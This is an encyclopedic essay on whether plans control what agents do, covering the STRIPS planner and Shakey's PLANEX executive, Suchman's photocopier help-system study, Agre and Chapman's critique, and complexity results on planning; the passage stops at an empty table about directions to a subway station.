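# Plans and Situated Action: Do Plans Control What Agents Do?

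## What a plan was in early artificial intelligence

In artificial intelligence (AI), a plan is a representation, made before or during action, of what an agent is to do. For about twenty-five years after 1960, most AI researchers assumed that an intelligent agent, whether a person or a robot, first works out a plan and then carries it out, much as a computer runs a program. In the mid-1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the computer scientists Philip Agre, David Chapman and Rodney Brooks attacked that assumption. They argued that action depends, moment by moment, on its material and social circumstances. Suchman called action seen in this way "situated action". The dispute matters in practice because, if capable agents do act on plans, reading an agent's plan should tell an observer a good deal about what the agent will do.

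### The plan as a program

The idea came from psychology. When George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* in 1960, many experimental psychologists explained behavior as a set of learned responses to stimuli. A rival school, whose best-known member was Edward Tolman, held that an animal acts on an inner map of its surroundings. In the opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram sided with Tolman but accepted the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's objection that Tolman's theory left the animal "buried in thought". A map may show a rat where the food is, but it does not make the rat go to it. They proposed the Plan, which they capitalized, to close this gap between knowledge and action.

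Agre's (1988) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, quotes the book's definitions. A Plan is a "hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order in which operations are performed. It is hierarchical because it consists of smaller Plans, which consist of still smaller ones, down to single movements. The three psychologists proposed, as a scientific hypothesis, that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer". They held that a creature executes a Plan when that Plan is in fact controlling what the creature does and in what order. Their definition of execution therefore included the idea that plans cause action from the start.

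Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, name this book as the main source of the word "execution" in AI and suspect the word did some harm. To execute an order is to carry it out with almost no room for interpretation, so people who talk of executing plans tend to imagine that the plans are nearly complete and that following them is nearly trivial.

The psychologists also used "Plan" more loosely, for a rough sketch of a course of action. Their example is a person who decides, while brushing their teeth, to answer some letters after lunch, and who works out whom to write to, what to say and where to find a stamp only when the time comes. Agre, in his contribution to *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), argued that the psychologists' book had conflated two theories. In one, the agent takes a whole Plan from a library and executes it, which explains the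 structure of its behavior but makes it almost entirely inflexible. In the other, the agent assembles its Plan bit by bit as it goes, which explains its flexibility, but the Plan no longer explains the structure of its behavior. This seems a fair criticism, and the ambiguity is one reason why defenders and critics of plans have so often misunderstood each other.

AI researchers took up the idea but changed the emphasis. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had no detailed theory of how anyone makes a new Plan. Agre (1997) points out in *Computation and Human Experience* that AI researchers worked hard on that problem and mostly treated execution as the easy part.

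### The planning problem

Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) describe the standard planning problem in *AI Planning*, a survey of about thirty years of research. A planner, the part of a system that constructs plans, receives descriptions of the world's initial state and the goal, along with a set of operators. Each operator describes a type of action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and its effects, the facts that the action changes. The planner looks for an arrangement of operators in which each one's preconditions hold when it is applied and the goal holds at the end.

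The most influential early planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote to direct the institute's wheeled robot, Shakey. It predicts the effects of actions using an internal representation called a world model, which in STRIPS is a collection of logical statements about rooms, doors, boxes and the robot. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) explains how the program avoids the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit axioms for this, for instance that a box stays where it is when the robot drives somewhere else. STRIPS gives each operator a list of statements to delete from the model and a list to add, and assumes that everything else stays the same.

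Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a small case. The robot is in room R1 and a box is in the next room, R2. Door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1, and there are two operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU (door, from, to) | The robot is in "from"; the door connects "from" and "to" | The robot's old location | The robot is in "to" |
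| PUSHTHRU (object, door, from, to) | The robot and the object are in "from"; the door connects "from" and "to" | The old locations of both | The robot and the object are in "to" |

STRIPS works backwards from the goal.

1. It tries to prove from the model that a box is in R1, and fails. The proof could go on if the model contained the statement that this box is in R1. PUSHTHRU can add that statement, so STRIPS selects it.
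2. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU become a new goal: the robot and the box must be in the same room, with a door from there into R1. The box is in R2, so what is missing is the robot's presence in R2.
3. GOTHRU can add that. Its own preconditions already hold, since the robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2.
4. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the model, which now places the robot in R2. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU hold in this new model, so STRIPS applies that operator too, and the goal becomes provable.

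The resulting plan has two steps: go through D1 into R2, then push the box through D1 into R1. The robot has not moved yet, because all of this took place in the model. In larger problems, several operators usually look relevant at each point, so the search branches into a tree.

### Execution and replanning

An executive is the part of a system that carries out plans. Shakey's executive was a program called PLANEX. For each step of a plan, PLANEX has the set of facts that must be true for the plan to succeed from that step on. Before every action, it tests these sets against the current world model, starting from the end of the plan, instead of simply performing the next step in the list. In the box example, it first checks whether the box is in R1, and if so, it stops. If not, it checks whether the robot and the box are both in R2, and if so, the robot pushes the box. If that test also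 fails, it checks whether the robot is in R1 and the box is in R2, and if so, the robot goes through the door. If the robot gets stuck on the way, the last test still passes and PLANEX tries the door again. If someone has already carried the box into R1, and the model records this, PLANEX skips the push. When every test fails, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

The two operators above do not account for closed doors. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces how Fikes expected a longer run to go, with operators that require an open door. The task is to bring three boxes together, and STRIPS produces a six-step plan: go to box 1, push it to box 2, go to room R2, go to box 3, push box 3 into room R1, and push it to box 2. The world model has box 1 in the wrong place, omits another box that stands in the way, and lists door D1 as open when it is shut.

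The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into the unknown box. It backs away, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to the model and tries another route. Box 1 is not where the model had it, so the robot takes another picture to correct the entry. The corrected model shows that box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX omits the first push. The robot then drives to D1 and finds it closed. No remaining part of the plan can get around this failed precondition, so PLANEX returns the problem to STRIPS. STRIPS has to find a way to reach any point from which the old plan could continue, rather than solve the whole task again. It finds a five-step detour through a third room that ends just before the last step of the original plan. The robot makes the detour and performs that last step, and the three boxes are together.

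Hendler and colleagues mention a film of Shakey in which Charley Rosen, the laboratory's founder, appears in a sinister cloak and moves the boxes while the robot is working. PLANEX recovered from this interference as well.

Agre and Chapman later described the usual arrangement as a smart planner with a dumb executive. PLANEX was a little more capable than that, since it could skip steps, repeat them, and sometimes substitute a different door or room. But it could notice only facts that STRIPS had already listed as relevant to the plan. The group at the Stanford Research Institute knew of the limits. Fikes and colleagues note that many troubles of execution would vanish if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they reject this as too inefficient. In the same year, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, suggested that people might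 one day call their plans "simple", meaning linear sequences of actions by one robot with one goal in a world where nothing else moves. Nilsson (1973), in *A Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System*, then deliberately combined planning and execution.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation or history, with no fixed sequence of steps. Some writers count policies as plans. LaValle (2020) does so in *A plan*, arguing that a list of steps is no use to a decision maker who cannot predict future states. PLANEX's three tests for the box amount to part of a policy, covering only the situations along the planned route. A reactive system selects each action from present input and little stored state, without constructing a plan. A programmer could build one by writing the same three tests into a robot as fixed rules, without STRIPS. The robot would fetch the box with the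 same two movements, but it would have nothing to fall back on when no rule applied.

### Three claims about plans

The view that the critics attacked contains at least three claims that are easy to confuse. The causal claim is that a plan determines an agent's actions. The design claim is that the best way to build a capable agent is with a planner and a mechanism that executes its plans. The prediction claim is that someone who knows an agent's plan can predict what it will do.

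Shakey shows that plans can control an agent's actions even when the original plan is a poor predictor of them. In the run that Fikes traced, the causal claim holds about as well as it could for anything, because each action came from a plan, old or new, checked against the model. Yet an observer who had read the original six steps would have predicted the run badly. The robot attempted nine actions, five of them from a plan that did not exist when it set out, and only the last of the original six had its intended effect under the original plan. The observer would have been right only that the boxes would end up together. Knowing an agent's plan may therefore be more useful for predicting the outcome than for predicting the actions that lead to it.

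Suppose the box-fetching robot has a planner that prints out the two-step plan, but only the fixed rules drive the motors. As long as nobody interferes, a reader could predict every movement from the printout even though it causes none of them, so in this case the prediction claim is true and the causal claim is false.

Whether the design claim holds depends on the job. With two rooms and one box, the rules do as well as STRIPS and need no search, so a planner is a poor way to build this robot, even though a robot built that way would act on its plans. If the robot has fifty rooms, doors that people open and shut all day, and a different errand every morning, a planner looks much better, because nobody wants to write rules for each errand. Reid Simmons, who was building such robots at Carnegie Mellon University, made the related point in Hammond and colleagues that robots that monitor everything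 and respond by stimulus-response rules react quickly but do not scale well as their tasks become more complex and numerous. In the larger building, however, a planning robot would succeed partly by replanning. The design claim would then be true, but the prediction claim would be false, at least for individual steps, because an observer who had read only the first plan could not predict the steps that replanning changed.

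### The critics

Suchman worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) described the prevailing view that plans come before action and prescribe it at any level of detail, and proposed treating them as resources for action instead. Agre and Chapman were at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Brooks was building mobile robots. Chapman later wrote in *AI Magazine* that several researchers, Chapman among them, had realized independently in 1985 that activity does not require plans. Even if they started separately, they were soon in contact. In the thesis acknowledgments, Agre thanked Suchman for an introduction to "the intellectual cultures within which I first believed what I heard myself saying", Chapman for years of discussion and for writing Pengi, a program that plays a video game without following a plan, and Brooks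 for commenting on drafts and serving on the thesis committee. Agre and Chapman drew on Suchman's work in their essay of the same year, and wrote of the claim that plans cause action, "We do not believe this claim." By 1990 Agre had moved to the University of Chicago and was arguing the case on a conference panel with Simmons and other builders of planning systems, several of whom had begun to leave many of their robots' decisions until execution.

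## Suchman's account of plans as resources for action

Suchman, an anthropologist, came to the subject by watching people try to follow instructions. The 1985 report was a doctoral thesis, and a book with the same title followed in 1987. In both, Suchman argues that a plan is a resource that people consult before they act and cite afterwards, much as a traveler uses a map, but that it does not produce their actions. The argument comes mostly from sociology, and Suchman used a study of people struggling with a photocopier to show what goes wrong when designers ignore this view.

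### Two navigators

The report opens with a contrast drawn by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, as summarized by Gerald Berreman, Suchman's thesis advisor. A European navigator begins with a course charted according to general principles and relates every move to it. When something unexpected happens, he first alters the plan and then responds, much as Shakey had to wait for a new plan at the closed door. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the western Pacific, begins with an objective. He sets off towards it and steers by whatever is available, including the wind, the waves, the current, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any time during the voyage, but he could not say what route he is taking.

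Suchman argues that all purposeful action, "however planned or unplanned", is fundamentally like Trukese navigation. She does not mean that Europeans plan and the Trukese do not. A European navigator also has to handle the boat in the water he actually meets. He differs from the Trukese navigator in having an account of the voyage in advance, which is his plan. Suchman criticizes cognitive science for mistaking this account for what steers the boat.

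The contrast alone cannot establish this. Gladwin describes the European as carrying out his plan almost mechanically, so his example supports the causal claim for Europeans and counts against it only for the Trukese. He also allowed that the Trukese navigator has a plan if intending to reach a particular island counts as one. An observer who knew of that intention could predict the landfall but very little of the route, and someone who had read Shakey's first plan was in much the same position. Suchman needed an argument about plans in general to show that the European's plan does not control how he steers either.

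### Why instructions are always incomplete

Suchman's argument draws on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel named. Sociologists in the tradition of Émile Durkheim had explained conduct by norms that exist before people act and constrain what they do. Garfinkel objected that this treats a person as a "cultural dope" who only complies with the options the culture supplies. Ethnomethodologists instead study the everyday methods by which people make sense of one another and make their own conduct intelligible. Suchman in effect extended Garfinkel's objection from norms to plans.

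The argument's first premise is the ethnomethodologists' view that all language in use is indexical. What a speaker means on a given occasion depends on circumstances that the words point to but do not describe. Philosophers usually reserve the term "indexical" for a special class of words, such as "I", "here" and "now", whose meaning depends on who says them, where and when. Suchman borrows an example from the linguist John Gumperz, in which one secretary asks another whether she will be there for ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break, though nobody had mentioned one. One could afterwards write a rule that such a question near break time is a request to leave the office, but Gumperz thought rules of this kind too narrow to cover many situations and too loose to predict what people will answer.

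The next premise is that adding more words does not solve the problem. Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more accuracy he demanded, the longer the task became, and the students gave up when he told them that he would rely on the literal text alone. They could not finish because everything they wrote to explain the conversation itself needed explaining. Suchman concludes that nobody can make instructions, or plans, complete, and that every instruction includes an unwritten "et cetera".

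Instructions nevertheless work quite well most of the time because, on this account, the person following them uses judgment about the situation to supply what is missing. Suchman cites a study by Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes of science lessons in a third-grade classroom, where children came up in pairs to try an experiment with two similar pans of water. One child failed at one pan while a partner succeeded at the other, and soon the children were calling the successful pan the lucky one. Later two children rushed for it together, and the one who lost succeeded with the unlucky pan anyway. After that, the children still waited their turn for the lucky pan and left the other alone. They were reasoning sensibly from what they had seen, but they had not yet learned that the choice of pan was irrelevant, and no set of instructions can list everything that is irrelevant.

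If these premises hold, a plan alone cannot determine what a person will do. The AI researcher James Allen had pointed out that turning on a light usually means flipping a switch, but may mean tightening the bulb in a basement or hitting the wall in an old house. Allen wanted a logical language that could handle this variation. Suchman concluded that an action's course "cannot be predicted from knowledge of the actor's prior intent". This directly contradicts the prediction claim, at least for the details of an action. Suchman considered the vagueness of plans useful because it lets people say what they intend without describing how they will do it. Afterward, people can also use the plan as a tidy report of what they did, leaving out everything the plan never mentioned.

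This seems a sound argument that plans are insufficient, but a weaker one that they are not causes, because a cause rarely suffices by itself. A spark starts a fire only where there is something to burn, and a plan that needs judgment to complete it may still be part of why someone turned left. But Suchman went further and wrote that plans belong to action as products of our reasoning about it, "not as the generative mechanism of action". In support, the report mentions a driver who brakes without a prior plan when a child runs into the road, and people who intend to do something and never do it. These cases show that some purposeful acts need no prior plan and that some plans lead to no act, but they leave open what happens when a person makes a plan and then carries it out.

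### The canoe in the rapids

In the 1987 book, Suchman gives an example of this last kind, a canoeist about to run a series of rapids. Above the rapids, the canoeist plans a way down, perhaps to keep left, pass between two rocks and then pull hard to the right. But Suchman writes that when it comes to handling the canoe in the currents, you "abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available to you". The plan is still useful because its purpose, as Buteau quotes the book in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, is to obtain "the best possible position from which to use those embodied skills". By embodied skills, Suchman means abilities like walking or driving, which people exercise without consulting rules.

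The best-known objection to the example comes from Vera and Simon (1993), whose *Situated Action* argued more generally that manipulation of symbols in the head can account for situated action. They found the claim about the canoe "extremely counterintuitive". They note that stunt performers often say planning is 99 percent of the work and keeps them from getting hurt. In their view, a canoeist who is likely to have to abandon the plan should not attempt the rapids, because the result may be a plunge over a waterfall or a head split on a rock. They add that most plans are strategies that determine each action from current information, rather than fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for the rapids therefore includes ways of recovering when the canoe goes off course.

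This objection is partly mistaken. Vera and Simon present the example as saying that the plan would serve no purpose once the canoeist was in the rapids, but Suchman says its purpose is to put the canoeist in the best position there. They concede in a footnote that, on the same page of the book, Suchman allows the plan to determine the initial conditions, but they call the discussion contradictory at best. That criticism is partly fair. If the plan determines where the canoe enters the rapids, it has already helped to cause what follows. And a canoeist who meant to pass to the left of a rock, and does so by a dozen improvised strokes, has hardly abandoned the plan. Suchman's sentence about falling back on skill is an overstatement, and her sentence about position better describes what planning does here.

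The point about strategies is harder to judge because it changes what the word "plan" refers to. A strategy that determines each stroke from the state of the water is a policy, and a canoeist who has one may well be following it all the way down. But it is not the plan the canoeist described on the bank, and much of it consists of the skills Suchman had in mind. Vera and Simon can defend the causal claim this way, but doing so weakens the prediction claim, because someone who knew the whole strategy still could not predict the strokes without knowing what every current would do.

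### The photocopier and its help system

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), the second edition of the book, Suchman traces the photocopier study to a commercial problem. Xerox had launched a large copier with many features. Its advertisement showed a figure in a white lab coat and promised that users need only press the green start button. Customers complained that the machine was "too complicated", and a group of managers asked the research center in Palo Alto for help. Suchman watched new users in offices for about twenty hours and was as confused by the machine as they were. When the center installed one, its own scientists had trouble with it too, so the cause was not general ignorance of technology.

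Suchman's colleagues responded by building an "expert help system" that would coach the user from a video display attached to the copier. Richard Fikes, who had co-developed STRIPS before moving to Xerox, designed the system. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) describes the idea behind such systems as making a machine that understood its users when they could not understand it.

The user first answered questions on the screen about the originals and the copies wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan, and presented it as instructions, one display at a time. To decide what to show next, it worked backwards from the last step of the plan, as PLANEX had done, until it found a requirement that the machine's present state did not meet, and showed the instruction that would meet it. This often worked well. Two users who repeated a job with a smaller image had left the cover closed from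 the first attempt, so the program skipped the instructions for placing the document and went straight to the one for starting.

Fikes's design also assumed that users who followed the program's instructions were following its plan, since the instructions conveyed that plan. Whenever the machine's state changed in a way that fitted the plan, the program therefore treated the change as the user completing the current step. Suchman compares the program's limited view of the user to watching someone through a keyhole. The program could detect only actions such as opening or closing a cover, putting paper into a tray or selecting something on the display. It had no access to what users said, what they were looking at or what was printed on their pages, and it kept no history of what they had already done.

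Suchman videotaped people using the help system for the first time, including several eminent computer scientists. Many worked in pairs, which Suchman encouraged because partners explain to each other what they think is going on, and the researcher can hear them. Suchman chose tasks that had given new users trouble before, then left the participants to work on their own. The transcripts have four columns, which show, in order, the user's actions that the machine could not detect, the user's actions that it could detect, what the machine showed the user, and the designer's rationale for showing it. Misunderstandings become visible when the outer columns, which hold the user's and the designer's interpretations, disagree while the inner ones appear to match.

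In one session, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document on loose sheets. The copier's automatic document handler could take all three sheets at once, and the instruction on the display was to load every page. The users apparently did not consult it. They assumed that this copier, like older ones, took one page at a time. The following table summarizes what happened, with the columns in Suchman's order.

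| User's actions, undetected | User's actions, detected | What the machine showed or did | Designer's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user loads only the first page | A document is in the handler | An instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| She asks whether it made four of the first page, and looks at the display | Start | Four copies, a notice that they are finished, and an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
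| She holds the second page over the handler and asks whether the display says to put it in yet | The handler is empty | An instruction to remove the copies | The user has removed the originals |
| She puts in the second page | A document is in the handler | The instruction to remove the originals again | The originals are still there |
| She says that she has moved the original and put in the next one, and waits | None | No change | The user has yet to act |

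Suchman calls this a garden path, because the mistake goes unnoticed at first and causes trouble only later, when its source is hard to find. Any human helper would have known what was wrong from the user's question about four copies of the first page. The machine had no access to the question, and its notice that the copies were finished was short enough to be taken for a yes. At the end, the user and the machine were each waiting for the other to do something.

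The opposite trouble, a false alarm, occurred when two users wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The machine could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so its plan had two stages. The users first had to copy the document page by page on the glass to make a single loose master, then put the master in the document handler to make the five copies. An early display had explained this. When the users copied the first page, one sheet came out, and the display instructed them to slide the cover back and remove the original. One of them objected that they should have had five copies. They had done nothing wrong, but they took the single sheet as evidence of a failure and asked each other what to do. The display kept showing the next step, which did not help them because they believed the last step had failed. Later, when the machine did nothing for eleven seconds, they decided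 that they would have to go through the whole procedure five times. The machine was waiting for them to lower the document handler, an instruction they had read but taken for mere tidying up.

These users interpreted the machine as they would have interpreted a person. In conversation, people take a new instruction to mean that they carried out the last one properly, silence to mean that something is still missing, and a repeated instruction to mean that they should do the thing again or do it differently. The machine's displays changed for other reasons, but users still found meaning in them. An experiment by Garfinkel suggests how strong this tendency is. Students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone they believed was a counselor in another room. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them.

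Some users understood that the program's model of them was wrong. One pair had already made a loose master when they decided to redo their copies because the pages were in the wrong order. They still thought of the task as copying a bound document, so they left their job description unchanged, and the program displayed instructions to start a new master. One of them opened and closed the lid of the part used for bound documents, hoping the machine would "think we're done". Suchman notes that this would have worked if she had also closed the inner cover. They eventually went back to the questions and answered that the document was not bound.

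The study gives good evidence that the help system misread its users because it was designed to treat them as following its plan. The transcripts show what people said and did alongside what the sensors registered, so readers can check the interpretation. The study does not show how often such failures occur, because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty and every user was a beginner. The 2007 edition describes the work as a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry, closer to a study of instruction-following exercises than of ordinary office work.

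The study also does not rule out that plans in the users' heads caused what they did. The user who held the second page over the document handler planned to copy the pages one after another, which explains why she reached for the page before any instruction appeared. Suchman comes close to saying this when she remarks that the user's idea of what was going on supplied her with a logical next action. Someone could have predicted that action from the user's plan, but not from the machine's plan alone. The episode therefore counts against predicting people's behavior from plans that others ascribe to them, which is a narrower result than the failure of the prediction claim. Suchman accepted that the designer's plan directly determined what the machine did.

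### The argument after 1987

Suchman left the original chapters almost unchanged in the 2007 edition, adding footnotes that clarify, among other things, wording that had caused trouble. This was partly for historical reasons, since the book had been an intervention in the AI of its time, and partly because Suchman thought the argument held equally well twenty years later. In the new introduction, Suchman restates the central problem, which is that "prescriptive representations presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify". In other words, following a plan requires people to do things that the plan cannot fully spell out.

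This is easier to defend than the claim that plans do not generate action, because it concerns only what a plan can specify. Even someone who believes that plans cause action can accept it. But Suchman did not withdraw the stronger claim, which remains in the old chapters. In the new chapters, she widens the subject from the plans of 1980s AI to a larger class of things that people use to order their activities, and asks how people come to draw the line between humans and machines where they do.

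The introduction also extends the photocopier analysis to the latest conversational interfaces of the time. Suchman argued that a machine still registered only those user actions that changed its state, and so had far less access than its users to what was going on. Suchman (2021) later described the aim of this work as slowing down the "facile claims" made for the intelligent, interactive machine, and said the impulse came from studies of how people improvise mutual understanding in conversation.

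Machines can now take in more of a user's situation than the copier could. A present-day language model would probably have spotted the mistake, but only if the user asked it about the four copies of the first page or a camera showed it the page. Such models also write plans for themselves, and in 2026 researchers tested Suchman's claim about plans on AI agents that write software.

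## Agre and Chapman on plans as programs and plans as communication

Suchman argued that people use plans as resources, but did not describe a mechanism that could use them this way. Agre and Chapman took up this problem in their 1988 essay, which grew out of two position papers for a planning workshop in October 1987. They start from the idea that what plans are like depends on how agents use them, and compare two accounts of that use.

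### Two ways of using a plan

On the plan-as-program view, using a plan means executing an effective procedure, one that a machine can carry out without judgment. The planner builds the plan from primitive actions, such as PUT-ON(x, y), and specifies their order. The executive mechanically performs each primitive and checks only the conditions that the planner listed. It applies no knowledge of its own about blocks or kitchens, never substitutes or rearranges anything, and returns control to the planner if it gets into trouble. The plan therefore directly determines what the agent does. The view does not specify how the planner works, and the planner may use a great deal of knowledge about kitchens.

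On the plan-as-communication view, using a plan is like following instructions in English. The agent keeps deciding anew what to do, and the plan is one resource for deciding, equal to others such as the arrangement of the equipment or a string tied around a finger. The agent must work out how the plan bears on the situation, which can take any amount of thought. An agent can also pursue goals sensibly with no plan at all, as Agre and Chapman thought their game-playing program Pengi did.

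The two views also differ on how a plan represents action. A program covers the action exhaustively, and each of its primitives produces the same action in every context. When a plan is treated as communication, the meaning of an instruction depends on where and when someone uses it, and the instruction cannot cover everything and doesn't need to.

The two views rest on different accounts of activity. On the plan-as-program view, only the initial situation, which the planner receives, gets thorough consideration. Later circumstances can only select a branch that the planner provided or return control to the planner. On the plan-as-communication view, all activity takes place in some particular, ongoing situation, and the agent should treat events outside its control as opportunities rather than obstacles.

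Agre and Chapman give four reasons to doubt the plan-as-program view: making plans takes too much computation, the world is unpredictable, plans would need too much detail, and the view doesn't explain how a plan's symbols connect to actual things.

### The cost of making plans

If plans are programs, a planner has to write programs automatically, and Agre and Chapman object that this is computationally intractable. Their evidence was a set of theorems that Chapman proved in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) while analyzing a planner called TWEAK. The theorems appeared in a journal article in 1987.

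One theorem is that planning in TWEAK's notation is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. The proof turns a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape, into a planning problem. The initial state describes the tape, each of the machine's possible moves becomes an operator, and the goal is for the machine to halt. A plan that reaches the goal records the machine's computation, so a plan exists only if the machine halts, and Alan Turing had shown that no general procedure can determine whether a machine will halt. Chapman warned that this result is weaker than it may appear, because it needs an infinitely long initial state and shows that the shortest plan may be arbitrarily long, not that finding it takes much search. A companion theorem removes the infinite initial state but allows actions whose effects are calculated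 from the situation, such as adding one to a counter.

Another theorem concerns partly ordered plans, in which the planner leaves the order of some steps open. TWEAK has to check whether a fact will hold at a given point whatever order the steps are done in. With simple STRIPS-like operators it can do this quickly, even though the number of possible orders grows exponentially. But suppose block d has room for two blocks on top, and a plan contains three unordered steps that put a, b and c on d. There is still room for a after either b or c is placed, but not after both are. Checking one step at a time misses this. Chapman proved that once the effects of actions can depend on the situation in this way, the check is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

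Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) later located the difficulty more precisely in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*. They showed that planning is decidable if the language names only finitely many objects and has no function symbols, which can be used to construct endless new names. They also found that operators whose effects depend on the situation do not make it harder to determine whether a plan exists, contrary to what researchers had inferred from Chapman's result.

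Decidable problems can still be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied the simplest case, in which a state is a list of which of *n* facts are true. There are 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so the shortest plan has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With thirty facts, that is more than a billion. To find out whether a plan exists, a program can try each state as a halfway point, check whether both halves are possible, and split each half again in the same way. This takes little memory, because the program stores only about *n* states at a time, but it can take enormously long. Bylander proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This is true even if every operator has at most two preconditions and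 two effects.

Bylander also stated that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, which is the premise needed to use such theorems against theories of mind. But the theorems are about the worst case, which a planner may rarely meet. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) point out in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that most of the problems on which researchers test planners are NP-complete or easier, and that many planners do well on them. They add that part of the difficulty comes from exponentially long plans, which many applications never need. If plan length counts as part of the problem's size, and each step is easy to check, planning is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. It is still hard in the worst case, but it is then in the same class as many scheduling problems that people solve every day.

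The theorems also give little reason to favor improvisation over planning. Bylander's results apply to both deliberative and reactive planners because they concern the problem rather than the method. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of thirty disks takes more than a billion moves, and an agent that improvised them would still have to make them all. Agre and Chapman can argue that such problems are rare in everyday life, but a planner's designer can say the same. The objection rules out a planner that handles every problem and is always fast. Chapman had already suggested giving up some generality by using special methods for patterns that recur in many domains, such as the use of a limited resource.

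### Contingencies and opportunities

The objection from unpredictability is that other people and processes change the world while an agent is acting, so the agent cannot carry out a plan blindly. Agre and Chapman distinguish two reasons to change a plan, contingencies and opportunities. If you are going to the kitchen for a pen, a shut door is a contingency, and another pen on a desk you pass is an opportunity.

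A planner can prepare for a contingency it foresees by adding a branch to the plan. An executive can detect an unforeseen contingency when it makes an action's preconditions fail, as Shakey did at the closed door, but not when the preconditions still hold. Agre and Chapman's example is putting your pants on over your shoes, which may be possible but is usually not sensible. Opportunities are even harder to detect, since they do not obstruct the agent and almost anything might be one. The agent needs a new plan whenever following the old one is no longer sensible, and recognizing that takes an executive about as knowledgeable as the planner.

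Agre and Chapman think the original fault remains even if the planner makes a new plan when the old one fails, an approach they call interleaved planning. The plan still specifies an ideal future, and the executive still acts to make the world conform to it. The planner replans only after a breakdown, which they compare to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. The comparison fits Shakey, which found the unknown box by bumping into it.

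But PLANEX, Shakey's executive, could skip a push that was no longer needed, even when nothing had gone wrong. That opportunity involved a fact on which its plan depended. A plan to fetch the pen in the kitchen depends on facts about the door and the kitchen, so nothing in it would have made PLANEX look for a pen on the desk. Agre and Chapman are right that replanning after failure does not solve this problem, because nothing has failed.

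A better reply is to make a whole new plan after every observation. If such a system had the goal of having a pen, rather than of fetching that particular one, it would take the desk into account as soon as its sensors registered what was there. Shakey's designers had rejected constant replanning as too slow, so its merit depends on how long planning takes in the cases that arise. Constant replanning is also close to what Agre and Chapman recommend. Agre proposed in his thesis that an agent should continually rederive the reasons for its next action, and he built a program that reduced the computation this required by recording earlier reasoning and updating only what had changed. The remaining difference is whether the agent works out a sequence of future steps each time, or only what to do now.

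### Missing details and unidentified objects

Agre and Chapman base their objection about detail on a claim they think most researchers accept, that no system could produce completely detailed plans for realistic tasks. The executive therefore has to fill in details, and the planner needs some idea of which ones it can leave out. If the executive has no judgment, the planner has to spell out everything, including decisions that would be better made later, when the agent can see how things have turned out.

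Programmers' standard answer to this is to use subroutines. The planner draws on a library of subplans, each with a contract stating what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. It can then choose a subplan for going through a door without considering how to steer. Agre and Chapman reply that a subplan must satisfy its contract in all circumstances, which makes it very hard to write. They also doubt that every task divides so neatly, because a small concrete fact can affect the order in which an agent should pursue its larger goals. Someone who needs to carry a full tray through a door, for instance, might have to open the door before picking up the tray. These problems are less serious in a building with level floors and standard doors, where contracts are easier to satisfy, than on a crowded street.

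The last objection concerns reference. If a plan includes the action PUT-ON(A, B), the executive has to find out which things in front of it are A and B. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but Agre and Chapman observe that luggage in airports, cars in parking lots and turns on highways often take work to tell apart, and that any kind of knowledge may be relevant. Assuming an executive that simply matches symbols to objects also obscures the larger problem of working out which part of the plan matters at each moment.

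A separate vision system could find the suitcase if the plan described it as the brown one with a ribbon and only one suitcase fit that description. If two suitcases fit, the agent would have to reason about which one the traveler owns, perhaps from its weight or a label, and the part of the agent that uses the plan would no longer be a simple interpreter.

The objections about unpredictability, detail and reference therefore apply mainly to an executive without judgment. A designer could accept all three, build a much smarter executive and keep the planner. Such a system would still fit the design claim in a loose sense, but its plans would no longer determine its actions as programs do. Designers were likely to respond this way. Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, describes AI as committed in practice to a method rather than to any particular mechanism, so researchers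 expect each mechanism to prove inadequate and to help them design the next one. Agre had also complained in the thesis that one can view anything people do as planning, which makes the general idea very hard to refute.

### Directions to the subway

Agre and Chapman's main example of a plan used as communication is directions from Agre's apartment in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The route was hard to describe without a map. They gave a single sentence of directions to three people who did not know the area, and all three found the station easily. The following table pairs parts of the sentence with what the walkers had to work out for themselves.

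| Direction | What the walker had to supply |
|---|---|
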